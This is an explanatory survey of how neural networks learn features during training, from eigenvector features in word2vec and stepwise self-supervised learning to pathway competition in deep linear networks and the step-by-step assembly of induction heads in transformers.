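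Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, start from counts. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the share of all nearby word pairs that consist of words *i* and *j*, and let *P*ᵢ be the share of the text that is word *i*. If words occurred independently, *P*ᵢⱼ would equal *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. In its simplest form, their matrix *M* measures the departure from independence:

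*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

The entry for two words is 0 if they occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 if they occur together three times as often as that, and −2 if they never occur together. No entry can exceed 2.

They then simplify word2vec in two ways. They replace its loss with an approximation that is accurate for small dot products, and they weight the word pairs so that very common words don't dominate. With these changes the loss becomes

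*L* = (*g*/4) ‖*WW*ᵀ − *M*‖² + constant

where each row of *W* is a word's embedding, *g* is a constant, and ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of *WW*ᵀ is the dot product of two embeddings, so training tries to make these dot products match *M*. It can't match them all, because an embedding typically has a few hundred dimensions and the vocabulary has many thousands of words. The best solution with *d* dimensions uses the *d* eigenvectors of *M* with the largest eigenvalues. Along the feature for eigenvector *v* with eigenvalue λ, the coordinate of word *i* is √λ *v*ᵢ.

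A made-up vocabulary of four equally common words shows what such a feature looks like. Its matrix *M* is:

| | river | lake | minister | parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.8 | 0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| lake | 0.5 | 0.8 | −2 | −2 |
| minister | −2 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| parliament | −2 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The largest eigenvalue is 5.3. Its eigenvector has one sign for "river" and "lake" and the opposite sign for "minister" and "parliament", so the first feature is the topic. A model with only one dimension gives "river" and "lake" an embedding of 1.15 and the other two words an embedding of −1.15. Two more eigenvectors, both with an eigenvalue of 0.3, separate "river" from "lake" and "minister" from "parliament". The last eigenvalue is −2.7, and the model can't learn its eigenvector because *WW*ᵀ has no negative eigenvalues.

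The features are directions in the embedding space. Rotating all the embeddings together changes every coordinate but leaves the dot products and the loss the same, so this theory gives no reason to expect a feature to correspond to a single neuron.

### Learning one feature after another

In suitable units of time, gradient descent with very small steps changes the embeddings at the rate ½(*M* − *WW*ᵀ)*W*. Near the start, the embeddings are tiny, so *WW*ᵀ is negligible. The part of *W* along each eigenvector of *M* with a positive eigenvalue then grows exponentially, and the part with the largest eigenvalue grows fastest, much as under the plain Hebbian rule. As a feature approaches its final size, *WW*ᵀ cancels its part of *M* and the feature stops growing.

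When features start at the same small size, the time each takes to grow is roughly inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. In the four-word example, if every feature starts with a squared size of 0.0001, the distinctions within topics take about 13 times as long to appear as the topic itself. The loss falls in steps, one for each feature, with flat stretches between them. Stopping training early therefore gives nearly the same embeddings as training a model with fewer dimensions.

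This account is exact if the initial embeddings already line up with the leading eigenvectors. For random initial embeddings, Karkada and colleagues argue that the same behaviour follows as the starting size approaches zero, because the embeddings turn towards those eigenvectors while they are still small. They say this derivation still needs a rigorous proof.

### A test against real embeddings

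The simplified model and ordinary word2vec learned similar features in a similar order when trained on 2 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 10,000 most common words and 200 dimensions. The first three features corresponded to biography, government and geography. The words closest to the biography feature were names such as "jones" and "scott". By the hundredth feature, the closest words no longer had an obvious theme.

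The next table also includes embeddings computed directly from count matrices, without gradient descent. PMI (pointwise mutual information) is the logarithm of *P*ᵢⱼ/(*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ). Word2vec would match PMI exactly if it had enough dimensions. Positive PMI replaces the negative values with zero. The analogy test is to find the missing word in questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" The other two columns give the correlation with human ratings of word similarity.

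| Embeddings | Analogies correct | MEN similarity test | WordSim353 similarity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Computed from *M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Computed from positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Computed from PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The embeddings from *M* come close to word2vec on all three tests. PMI does badly because its values are very negative for pairs that almost never occur together, so a model with few dimensions wastes them on fitting those pairs. Positive PMI is nearly as good as *M* on word similarity, so most of the evidence that *M* is the better description comes from the analogies.

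Analogies also show how a more abstract concept can arise from these features. For each type of analogy, Karkada and colleagues took the differences between the embeddings of paired words, such as "went" and "going". A few leading features accounted for most of what these differences had in common. For verb tenses, many of these features related to history or change over time. Including more features made the direction they shared clearer at first, but later features added mostly noise.

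They also tested the two simplifications separately. The approximate loss hardly changed how the features grew. The weighting of word pairs produced the clean separation between steps, while in ordinary word2vec the features mix slightly as they grow.

### Stepwise learning from images

A similar theory applies to joint-embedding methods, which match two views of an image. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, analysed a linear version of one such method, Barlow Twins. The network multiplies an image *x* by a weight matrix *W* to produce *d* outputs. A matrix *C* contains the average product of each output on one crop with each output on the other, and the loss is

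*L* = ‖*C* − *I*‖²

where the identity matrix *I* has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal ones ask each output to agree across the two crops. The zeros ask different outputs to be unrelated to one another.

The network's features depend on a matrix Γ, which contains the average product of each pixel in one crop with each pixel in the other. An eigenvector of Γ with a large eigenvalue is a weighted combination of pixels, such as perhaps overall brightness, whose value tends to be large in magnitude and similar in both crops. When its weights start small, the network learns these combinations in order of eigenvalue, largest first, and each one lowers the loss by about 1. If the two crops were always identical, it would learn the ordinary principal components of the images.

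The predictions matched a simulation with 500 small photographs and ten outputs. Simon and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, a standard deep image network, with Barlow Twins and two other joint-embedding methods, SimCLR and VICReg. With small initial weights, all three showed clear steps, and the hidden layers changed at the same moments as the outputs. With ordinary settings the steps were less distinct, and some features seemed to appear a few at a time.

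The theory was less successful at predicting what the deep networks learned. Its predictions depend on the network's kernel, which measures how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. Predictions from the initial kernel agreed poorly with the results. Predictions from the kernel measured after training captured a little over half of the space of learned features, well above chance, but they can't be made in advance because they require the trained network.

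### What prevents collapse

A joint-embedding network can match its outputs for two views of an image by giving every image the same output, a failure called representational collapse. Next-token prediction avoids this problem because its targets are the actual tokens in the text, which a constant output can't match.

In the linear version of Barlow Twins, the loss itself rules out collapse. If all ten outputs are constant, or are copies of one useful feature, *C* can match the identity matrix in at most one direction, so the loss stays at 9 or above. To reach zero, the network must produce ten outputs that vary in different ways. The loss therefore equals the number of independent features still missing, which is why it falls by 1 at each step. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes the full method as first subtracting each output's average and dividing by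 its standard deviation. A constant output becomes zero after the subtraction, so it can't produce the required correlation of 1.

SimCLR instead trains the network to make two crops of the same image more similar to each other than to crops of other images. If the network gives every crop the same output, each of 256 candidates gets a probability of 1/256, for a loss of 5.55. The randomly paired words in word2vec serve the same purpose, because without them training could make every dot product larger.

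Two further methods, BYOL and SimSiam, have no loss term that pushes different images apart. *Barlow Twins* (2021) calls it surprising that they avoid collapse, and attributes this to an asymmetry between the two copies of the network. One copy has extra layers that predict the other's output, and the gradient doesn't pass through the other copy. A constant output would still minimise their loss, so the way the weights change during training is what prevents collapse. Simon and colleagues did not immediately see stepwise learning with BYOL, so their account may not extend to it.

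### Co-occurrence is not co-activation

The exact results cover a narrow range of models. Word2vec has no non-linear hidden units and gives "bank" one embedding, whether the text is about rivers or money. Its matrix *M* also records only pairs of words, whereas a language model predicts each token from a whole sequence. Karkada and colleagues note that the corresponding target for a language model has one dimension for every position in the sequence, and they have not solved that case. Researchers therefore have to track features in language models across training checkpoints.

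Both theories also rely on pairwise statistics of their inputs, which miss much of the structure in photographs. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, argue that many important regularities, such as edges, depend on relationships among more than two pixels. A non-linear network can use such regularities, but the theories' equations don't describe how it learns them.

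The order of learning also depends on the loss. These models commonly learn the strongest regularity first, but *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, a differently weighted squared-error loss makes all the features grow at the same time.

Co-occurrence is a property of the data, so the counts in *M* are fixed before training begins, whereas co-activation depends on the network and, for hidden units, changes with the weights. Word2vec's input has one unit per word, and each training example activates only one of them. The units for "river" and "lake" are therefore never active together, yet the two words acquire similar embeddings. The spellings "color" and "colour" rarely appear in the same article, but they can also acquire similar embeddings because they occur near the same other words.

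The Barlow Twins loss penalizes co-activation among the output units. If two units respond to the same images in the same way, their entry in the cross-correlation matrix *C* is far from zero, and training changes the weights to make their responses less alike.

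## Why do some pathways win during training?

The data determine which regularities are worth representing, but a large network usually has many pathways that could represent the same regularity. Gradient descent often doesn't strengthen them equally. How fast a pathway grows depends on how strong it already is, and a pathway that reduces the error also reduces the training signal for the others.

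The theory is clearest for deep linear networks. Their training is non-linear because weights in successive layers multiply one another, even though the networks contain no non-linear functions.

### The growth of one pathway

Take a pathway with two weights in series, *u* into a hidden unit and *v* out of it. Its strength is the product *a* = *uv*, which is how much the output changes when the input rises by 1. Let *s* be the average product of the input and the target, for an input with mean 0 and variance 1. This literature calls *s* the input-output correlation, although it can exceed 1. The loss is then ½(*s* − *uv*)² plus a constant, and with very small training steps the weights change at the rates

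τ d*u*/d*t* = *v*(*s* − *a*) and τ d*v*/d*t* = *u*(*s* − *a*)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Each weight's rate of change includes the other weight, so while both are small, neither grows quickly.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and the strength follows

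d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)/τ

Features in the simplified word2vec model grow by an equation of the same form. They grow slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as the remaining error, here *s* − *a*, approaches zero. A pathway that starts at strength *a*₀ reaches half its final strength after a time of (τ/(2*s*)) ln((*s* − *a*₀)/*a*₀). If *a*₀ is 0.001, this takes about 1.3τ for *s* = 3 and 3.5τ for *s* = 1. When the pathway with *s* = 3 is half learned, the one with *s* = 1 has reached only about 1.4% of its final strength.

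Saxe and colleagues separated the correlations between the inputs and outputs of a larger network into modes. Each mode pairs one weighted combination of the inputs with one weighted combination of the outputs, and its *s* measures how strongly the two vary together. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights line up with the modes, each mode grows independently by the same equation. Simulations that started with small random weights followed nearly the same curves.

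A hidden layer of 10 units ends up with only the 10 strongest modes, just as word2vec is limited by its number of dimensions. Training can pause at other sets of modes, but they are unstable.

When the data form a hierarchy, the broadest distinctions tend to have the largest *s*, so the network learns them first. The overview *Neural networks* (2023) describes how Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli used this in 2019 to model child development, in which broad categories also come before finer ones.

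Non-linear networks can behave similarly. In the 2013 work, Saxe and colleagues trained a network with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, to produce 1,000 features for each of 32 items arranged in a hierarchy. Its modes grew along curves close to the linear prediction. The researchers cautioned that this agreement probably depends on the task, and that the prediction should become inaccurate once the units leave their nearly linear range.

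### Two pathways for the same correlation

Now suppose that two parallel pathways can both supply a correlation of *s* = 1. One starts with a strength of 0.002 and the other with 0.001. If each pathway has *L* layers of equal weights, the equation for pathway *i* becomes

d*a*ᵢ/d*t* = *L* *a*ᵢ^(2 − 2/*L*) (1 − *a*₁ − *a*₂)/τ

Both pathways have the same remaining error, and both stop growing when their strengths add up to 1. The table gives the final strengths, calculated from this equation rather than measured in a trained network.

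| Layers of weights | Pathway that starts at 0.002 | Pathway that starts at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.966 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.991 | 0.009 |

Depth matters because a weight's update is proportional to the product of the other weights in its pathway. With one layer there are no other weights, so both pathways grow by the same amount and the initial lead becomes negligible. With two layers, each pathway grows in proportion to its strength, and the ratio stays at 2 to 1. With three layers, *a* grows in proportion to *a*^(4/3) times the remaining error, so the stronger pathway grows faster even in percentage terms.

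In the three-layer case, each weight *w* is the cube root of its pathway's strength, so the weights start at 0.126 and 0.100. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to *w*² times the error, so the reciprocals of the weights, which start at 7.94 and 10, fall by equal amounts and stay 2.06 apart. At the end of training, the reciprocals are 1.01 and 3.07, which gives weights of 0.988 and 0.325 and strengths of 0.966 and 0.034.

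In this calculation, the losing pathway stops growing because the winner has removed the error, but nothing shrinks it. With three layers, weight decay would shrink it towards zero. A weight's percentage growth rate is then proportional to *w* times the error, while decay removes the same percentage from every weight. Once growth and decay balance in the winner, decay exceeds growth in the loser because its *w* is smaller. With two layers, the percentage growth rate doesn't depend on *w*, so both pathways remain.

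The number of layers can also determine which pathway dominates when both start with equal strength. If a two-layer pathway and a three-layer pathway both start at 0.001, the two-layer pathway ends at 0.996 and the three-layer pathway at 0.004. The deeper pathway is also more sensitive to its initial strength. On its own, it would need 9.1τ to reach half strength from 0.001 and 20.7τ from 0.0001, while the two-layer pathway would need 3.5τ and 4.6τ.

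A temporary disadvantage can have a lasting effect. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that when one pathway of a two-pathway linear network was impaired early in training, the other pathway learned more of the feature. The effect grew as depth increased from 2 to 13 layers.

### Why large training steps can spread the work

These results assume extremely small training steps. With such steps, parallel pathways tend towards a "winner-takes-all" outcome, a finding Kim and Lee (2026) credit to Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022). In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, Kim and Lee found that the winner can lose much of its lead when the steps are larger.

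The reason is the sharpness of the solution, meaning how steeply the loss curves upwards around it. Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only where the sharpness is below 2/η. Anywhere sharper, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. For pathways with *L* layers of equal weights, Kim and Lee derived the sharpness as

*L* Σᵢ *a*ᵢ^(2 − 2/*L*)

In the three-layer example, the sharpness is 3 if one pathway has all the strength and 2.38 if two pathways have half each. With a learning rate of 0.75, gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is below 2.67, so it can settle at the even split but not at the single-pathway solution. With two layers, the sharpness is the same however the strength is divided between the pathways.

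Kim and Lee simulated two pathways of 20 layers. At first the weights were small and the sharpness was low, so one pathway took over, as it does with small steps. As that pathway approached full strength, the sharpness rose above the limit and the output began to oscillate around the target. These oscillations gradually transferred strength to the other pathway until the sharpness fell back to the limit. The transfer stops at an uneven split if the learning rate is only a little too high for the single-pathway solution. If the rate is far too high, the weights can overshoot zero and the balancing fails.

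Kim and Lee saw the same change in a small tanh network with two three-layer pathways. They also tried pathways of unequal depth, from 3 to 7 layers, and found that large steps moved some of the strength to the deeper one. They argue that practical training often runs near the stability limit, which would make complete dominance less common than the small-step theory predicts. They did not test this in transformers.

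### The neural race reduction

In a linear network, every pathway is active on every input. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) adds gates, which switch units or connections on and off depending on the input. The units and connections that are on behave linearly. A ReLU unit can be described this way, because its output is the weighted sum multiplied by a gate that is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. But a ReLU's gate depends on the weights and can change during training, whereas Saxe and colleagues chose their gates in advance.

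When the gates are known, each pathway trains like a linear network on only the inputs that open all its gates. The update to a weight is the sum of the contributions from every pathway that uses it. Other things being equal, a pathway learns faster if its inputs and targets are more strongly correlated, and a weight learns faster if more pathways use it.

Their main example is a routing task with *M* groups of inputs and *M* groups of outputs. For each data point, the gates select one input group and one output group, and the network has to produce the right output for that pairing. Each input group has its own first-layer weights and each output group has its own last-layer weights, while all *M*² pairings share the hidden layer between them. If training pairs each input group with *K* output groups, each first-layer matrix is used in *K* trained pairings and the hidden layer is used in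 all *KM*.

The whole network then reduces to two equations for each mode. *B*₁ is the mode's strength in the first and last layers, and *B*₂ is its strength in the hidden layer:

τ d*B*₁/d*t* = (1/*M*) *B*₁*B*₂ (*S* − *B*₁²*B*₂*D*)

τ d*B*₂/d*t* = *B*₁² (*S* − *B*₁²*B*₂*D*)

*S* is the input-output correlation, *D* is the variance of the input, and the bracketed term is the remaining error. The factor 1/*M* appears because each outer matrix is used for only one in every *M* examples. When training starts from small weights, the hidden layer's strength becomes √*M* times that of the outer layers. With seven groups and *S* = *D* = 1, *B*₁ ends at about 0.72 and *B*₂ at about 1.91.

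A network could also solve the task with zero error by reserving a separate hidden pathway for every pairing. To compare the options, Saxe and colleagues let *P* pairings share each hidden pathway and trained every pairing. The hidden layer's learning speed is then proportional to *P*, and that of the outer layers to √*P*. With ten groups, and for the same weights and error, the hidden layer learns 100 times as fast with a single shared pathway (*P* = 100) as with separate pathways (*P* = 1), and the outer layers learn ten times as fast.

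The shared pathway learns faster because every example trains it, while a separate pathway learns only when its own pairing comes up, once in 100 examples. If a network contains both kinds, both reduce the same error, and the shared pathway removes it first.

### A test on unseen pairings

If the shared pathway wins, the network should handle pairings that were not in its training data, because the first layers convert every input group to the same internal code and each of the final layers can use that code. In a simulation with seven groups, Saxe and colleagues trained the network on 28 of the 49 pairings, and it gave the correct outputs for the other 21.

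Whether the shared solution wins depends on how many pairings the training includes. If each input group is paired with only a few output groups, sharing has less of a speed advantage, and errors on unseen pairings remain high. With ten groups, the shared solution won reliably once training covered about 40% of the pairings.

The researchers repeated the test with real images, transforming the inputs and the target labels by rotation and permutation, among other methods. MNIST's handwritten digits had 100 input and 100 output transformations, which made 10,000 pairings, and CIFAR-10's photographs had 1,600 pairings. Accuracy on unseen pairings again became nearly perfect when training covered about 40% of all pairings. The researchers still set the gates in these networks.

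The initial weights also had to be small for a shared pathway to win. Networks with large initial weights did equally well on the training pairings but failed on the rest. Large random weights already provide enough varied features to fit the training data, so the hidden code barely changes and remains different for each input group. We therefore can't tell from the training loss alone whether a shared pathway has won.

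### ReLU networks that set their own gates

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same race occurs in ordinary ReLU networks. Their network received an object and one of three contexts and was trained to output the object's properties. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. The researchers then looked for a gated linear network that would reproduce the ReLU network's training.

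The arrangement that matched had one pathway active in all three contexts and three more each active in two. No hidden neuron was specific to a single context. A gated network with a separate pathway for each context learned more slowly, and its loss curve didn't match.

Jarvis and colleagues proved that the matching arrangement is unique, apart from trivial changes such as reordering neurons, and that it learns fastest among those the ReLU network could implement. Most of the argument relies on a theorem that removing inputs or outputs from a pathway's data cannot increase its largest correlation. This leaves two candidate arrangements, which they compared by simulation. With four or five contexts, each context pathway was active in all but one context.

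Adding a second hidden layer made the results less consistent. The network still used a common pathway and pathways active in two of three contexts, but the timing varied across 100 runs, and the network did not always learn the ideal features. The common pathway typically formed around epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the data) and the context pathways only around epoch 12,000.

The evidence comes from small networks and artificial data with a clear structure. Any ReLU network can be turned into an equivalent gated network by copying its gates, but this explains little unless a few pathways are enough, because a gated network with thousands of pathways is as hard to understand as the original.

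### Gradient starvation

Different features can also compete if they predict the same answer. In a two-class task with the usual cross-entropy loss, the size of the error signal on an example is 1/(1 + *e*^*m*), where *m* is the margin by which the correct class leads. The signal falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.0067 at a margin of 5. If one feature alone produces a margin of 5, a second feature in the same example receives about a 75th of its original training signal.

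*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for such an effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. For example, suppose a single-layer classifier has one feature present in every example and another present in 10% of them. Each feature is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, except that the rare feature is 0 when absent. The weights start at zero. When the learning rate times the number of steps reaches 100, the common feature's weight is about 4.5 and the rare feature's is about 0.4. Without the common feature, the rare feature's weight would have reached 2.2.

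Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength that partly overlap across the examples, assuming two classes, weight decay, and a network so wide that its weights hardly move from their initial values. The last assumption is almost the opposite of the small-weight assumption in the race theories, so this kind of competition doesn't depend on multiplication between layers.

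Researchers trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. At first no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just fit between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, although the vertical one was as informative as before. Longer training, the Adam optimiser and ordinary weight decay did not restore the curved boundary.

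With a penalty on the squared logits, raising an already large margin adds more to the penalty than it removes from the rest of the loss. The dominant feature therefore stops growing sooner, which leaves some of the error signal for the other feature.

Starvation requires redundant features. In the first version of the task, the horizontal coordinate misclassified some points, so the error signals from those points trained the vertical one. Pezeshki and colleagues also note that starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is just as reliable on new data.

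### How dormant neurons compete

Random initial weights don't line up with any mode. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) describes how neurons in a two-layer network come to line up with one. At the start every neuron is dormant, meaning its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. Each neuron has a utility, the average product of its output and the network's remaining error.

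While a neuron is dormant, its weights turn quickly towards a direction with higher utility but grow slowly in size. The first neuron to reach a fixed size becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until they can reduce the loss no further. This changes the error, and therefore the utility of all the dormant neurons. As in the word2vec theory, the loss falls in steps, with a drop each time a neuron becomes active.

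Attention heads can compete in the same way. In a simplified transformer without softmax or MLP neurons, every dormant head turns towards the strongest component of the input that no active head has learned. The first to reach the threshold learns that component, and the others turn to the next. A head's output depends on a product of value, key and query weights, so it grows by the same kind of law as a three-layer pathway, in which small leads widen.

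Kunin and colleagues applied the theory to modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They trained a network with 18 hidden neurons on numbers from 0 to 19, encoding each number as a sum of three waves with sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the largest wave first and the smallest last, and a separate group of neurons specialised in each. The maximum utility, which drives a wave's growth, is proportional to the cube of the wave's size, so halving the size reduces the utility to an eighth.

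The paper's proof that its description is exact covers only one very simple type of network, in the limit as the initial weights approach zero. The theory covers two-layer networks, and the paper acknowledges that real loss curves often don't have visible steps.

### Why simple functions often come first

Kunin and colleagues cite several experiments suggesting that networks learn simple functions before complex ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. The growth equations suggest two reasons for it. Simple regularities such as word frequencies often have strong correlations, and pathways that multiply fewer weights start growing sooner. In the one-layer transformer described earlier, the direct path multiplies two matrices and a path through a head multiplies four. The direct path would have an advantage if all the weights started small, although real transformers don't necessarily start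 with such small weights.

Simplicity doesn't always decide which pathway wins. Jarvis and colleagues trained a ReLU network on four examples with three inputs. The first two inputs are each 1 or −1, and the class depends on whether they are equal, so no straight boundary using only these inputs can separate the classes. The third input is Δ for one class and −Δ for the other, so a straight boundary using only that input separates them whenever Δ is above 0.

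The network could use one pathway for each class or one for each example. A class pathway handles two examples whose first two inputs cancel, so its input-output correlation, averaged over the whole dataset, is Δ/2. An example pathway handles only one example, so nothing cancels, and its correlation is √(2 + Δ²)/4. The two correlations are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82, and the class pathway's is larger above that value. For example, the class and example correlations are 0.50 and 0.43 at Δ = 1, and 0.25 and 0.38 at Δ = 0.5.

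The ReLU network changed strategy close to that value. Below it, the network learned the non-linear boundary even though a linear one was available, because the non-linear one was faster to learn. By the same arithmetic, a shared pathway gains from more examples only if their signals reinforce one another.

### What decides the winner

In these models, a pathway's chance of winning depends on the strength of the correlation it can learn, how often inputs activate it, how many tasks share its weights, its initial strength and its depth. These factors can favor different pathways. For example, pathways A and B might both be able to learn the same correlation of 1. A starts with a strength of 0.01, while B starts at 0.001 but gets weight updates twice as large because twice as many tasks use its weights.

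With two layers, the equations give B a final strength of 0.73 and A 0.27, because B's faster learning makes up for a start ten times smaller. With three layers, A ends at 0.95 and B at 0.05, because B's more frequent use can't overcome its smaller start. Predicting which pathway will win in a deep network can therefore require knowing the initial weights as well as the data and how often each pathway is used.

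## How does a circuit assemble, step by step?

Weights in series grow slowly at first because each one's update depends on the others. Two attention heads in different layers also develop slowly at first when neither is useful without the other. The best-studied example is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared, for example, the circuit predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry". Researchers have tracked its formation in models of up to 13 billion parameters and have interfered with it during training in small models.

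### The circuit on a short string

Suppose the model has to predict the next token after A B C D A. As in the "Harry Potter" example, a previous-token head in an early layer marks the position of B as "preceded by A". An induction head in a later layer then matches the final A to that mark and copies B as the prediction.

If the matching position scores 5 and the other four score 0, the softmax gives B *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 4), or 97%, of the attention. Without the records, every position scores the same and B gets 20%. The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

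A standard transformer with one attention layer can't do this. Its key at B depends only on B and perhaps B's position, so the final A matches B equally well whether or not B came right after the first A. The model can learn from its training data that B often follows A, but it can't detect that B followed A earlier in this text.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a different arrangement of the circuit in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the final A to the first A and copies its position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This version also needs two layers.

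### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through one training run each. Some had one to six layers, with or without MLP neurons, and others had up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They identified induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualified if it attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and if its output raised the logit of the token it attended to.

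They also measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to improve its predictions without any change to its weights, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 within a short period early in training. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, in the geometric mean.

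Olsson and colleagues place the change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, although they give about 1 to 3 billion for the small models. Induction heads formed in the same period. The loss also briefly fell faster than before or after, which left a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

The changes in individual predictions fit this explanation. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

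### Causal and correlational evidence

Two things can change at the same time without one causing the other. Perhaps the layers start to use one another's outputs at this point, which might make induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible at the same time. The timing is also less precise for the large models, which had at most 15 checkpoints each, compared with 200 for the small ones.

Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. In the modified models, each head mixes the key at position *j* with the key at the position before it:

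*k*ⱼ′ = σ(α) *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Training sets the number α for each head, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The key at B can now include information about A without a previous-token head. In-context learning then developed even in a one-layer model, and earlier than usual in a two-layer model. The learning-rate schedule alone can't explain when in-context learning develops, because the modified models trained in exactly the same way as their controls. The schedule was a possible confound because the small models' learning rate was still increasing for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the period when in-context learning develops.

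The strongest evidence comes from ablation. In small models without MLP neurons, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. In small models with MLP neurons, the result is harder to interpret because attention and MLP layers can interact. The researchers did not run ablations on the full-scale models. The table gives their assessment of the evidence.

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP neurons | Large |
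|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The measure of in-context learning also has a weakness. It stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was about the same in small and large models. But predictions at the 50th token kept improving, and a further gain of 0.4 is probably harder from a better starting point. Other mechanisms may therefore contribute more later in training. Olsson and colleagues consider their case stronger for the moment of the change than for the end of training.

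### Why the change is abrupt

A previous-token head's output doesn't help with induction until another head uses it, and an induction head can't find the right position without that output. The induction head must also copy the token it attends to, because attending to B doesn't help if the head's output raises the wrong logit.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect with a loss that depends on the product of three quantities. If these are single numbers *a*, *b* and *c* whose product should be 1, they train like the weights of the three-layer pathway described earlier. The next table gives the time the product takes to reach 0.5, calculated from the same equations, where τ is again 1 divided by the learning rate. Each number still to be learned starts at 0.1, and the others start at their final value of 1.

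| Numbers still to learn | Product at the start | Time to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 0.001 | 9.1τ |
| *a* and *b* | 0.01 | 2.3τ |
| *a* only | 0.1 | 0.6τ |

When all three factors still have to be learned, their product takes 8.0τ to reach 0.1 but only another 2.0τ to reach 0.9. When only *a* has to be learned, progress is fastest at the start and there is no flat stretch. The loss can therefore drop suddenly even when each part would develop smoothly if the others were already in place.

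### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues tested this idea in two-layer transformers without MLP neurons. Each training example contained two images of characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from one of the same two classes. The model had to give the matching label. There were 50 classes and five labels, and the labels changed at random from one example to the next, so the model couldn't solve the task by memorising which label belonged to which class.

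Their method, which they call clamping, fixes chosen activations from the first step of training at the values a finished component would produce, while the rest of the network learns as usual. Clamping can show how the absence of one part delays another, whereas ablating a finished model shows which parts it uses. The researchers used a network with only one active head in the second layer, so that a single induction head had to form.

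| Already in place from the start | Still to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar to the full circuit |
| Whole first-layer computation | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
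| First layer and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three sub-circuits interact. One attends to the previous token and copies it forward, another matches the query to the right key, and the third copies the label to the output. Earlier explanations focused on finding the right position and often treated copying as easy. The previous-token head's attention pattern is a common measure of progress, but it made little difference on its own.

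Singh and colleagues then varied the data. Adding classes delayed matching but not copying, while adding labels delayed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the full circuit. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this.

### More heads than the task needs

With all eight second-layer heads available, several became induction heads. The strongest solved the task with about 98% accuracy with the other seven removed, and those seven together did about as well without it. Removing any one of the seven had almost no effect, which could wrongly suggest that they did nothing.

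The first layer had similar redundancy. Three of its heads attended to the previous token, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. The connections between the two layers were many-to-many.

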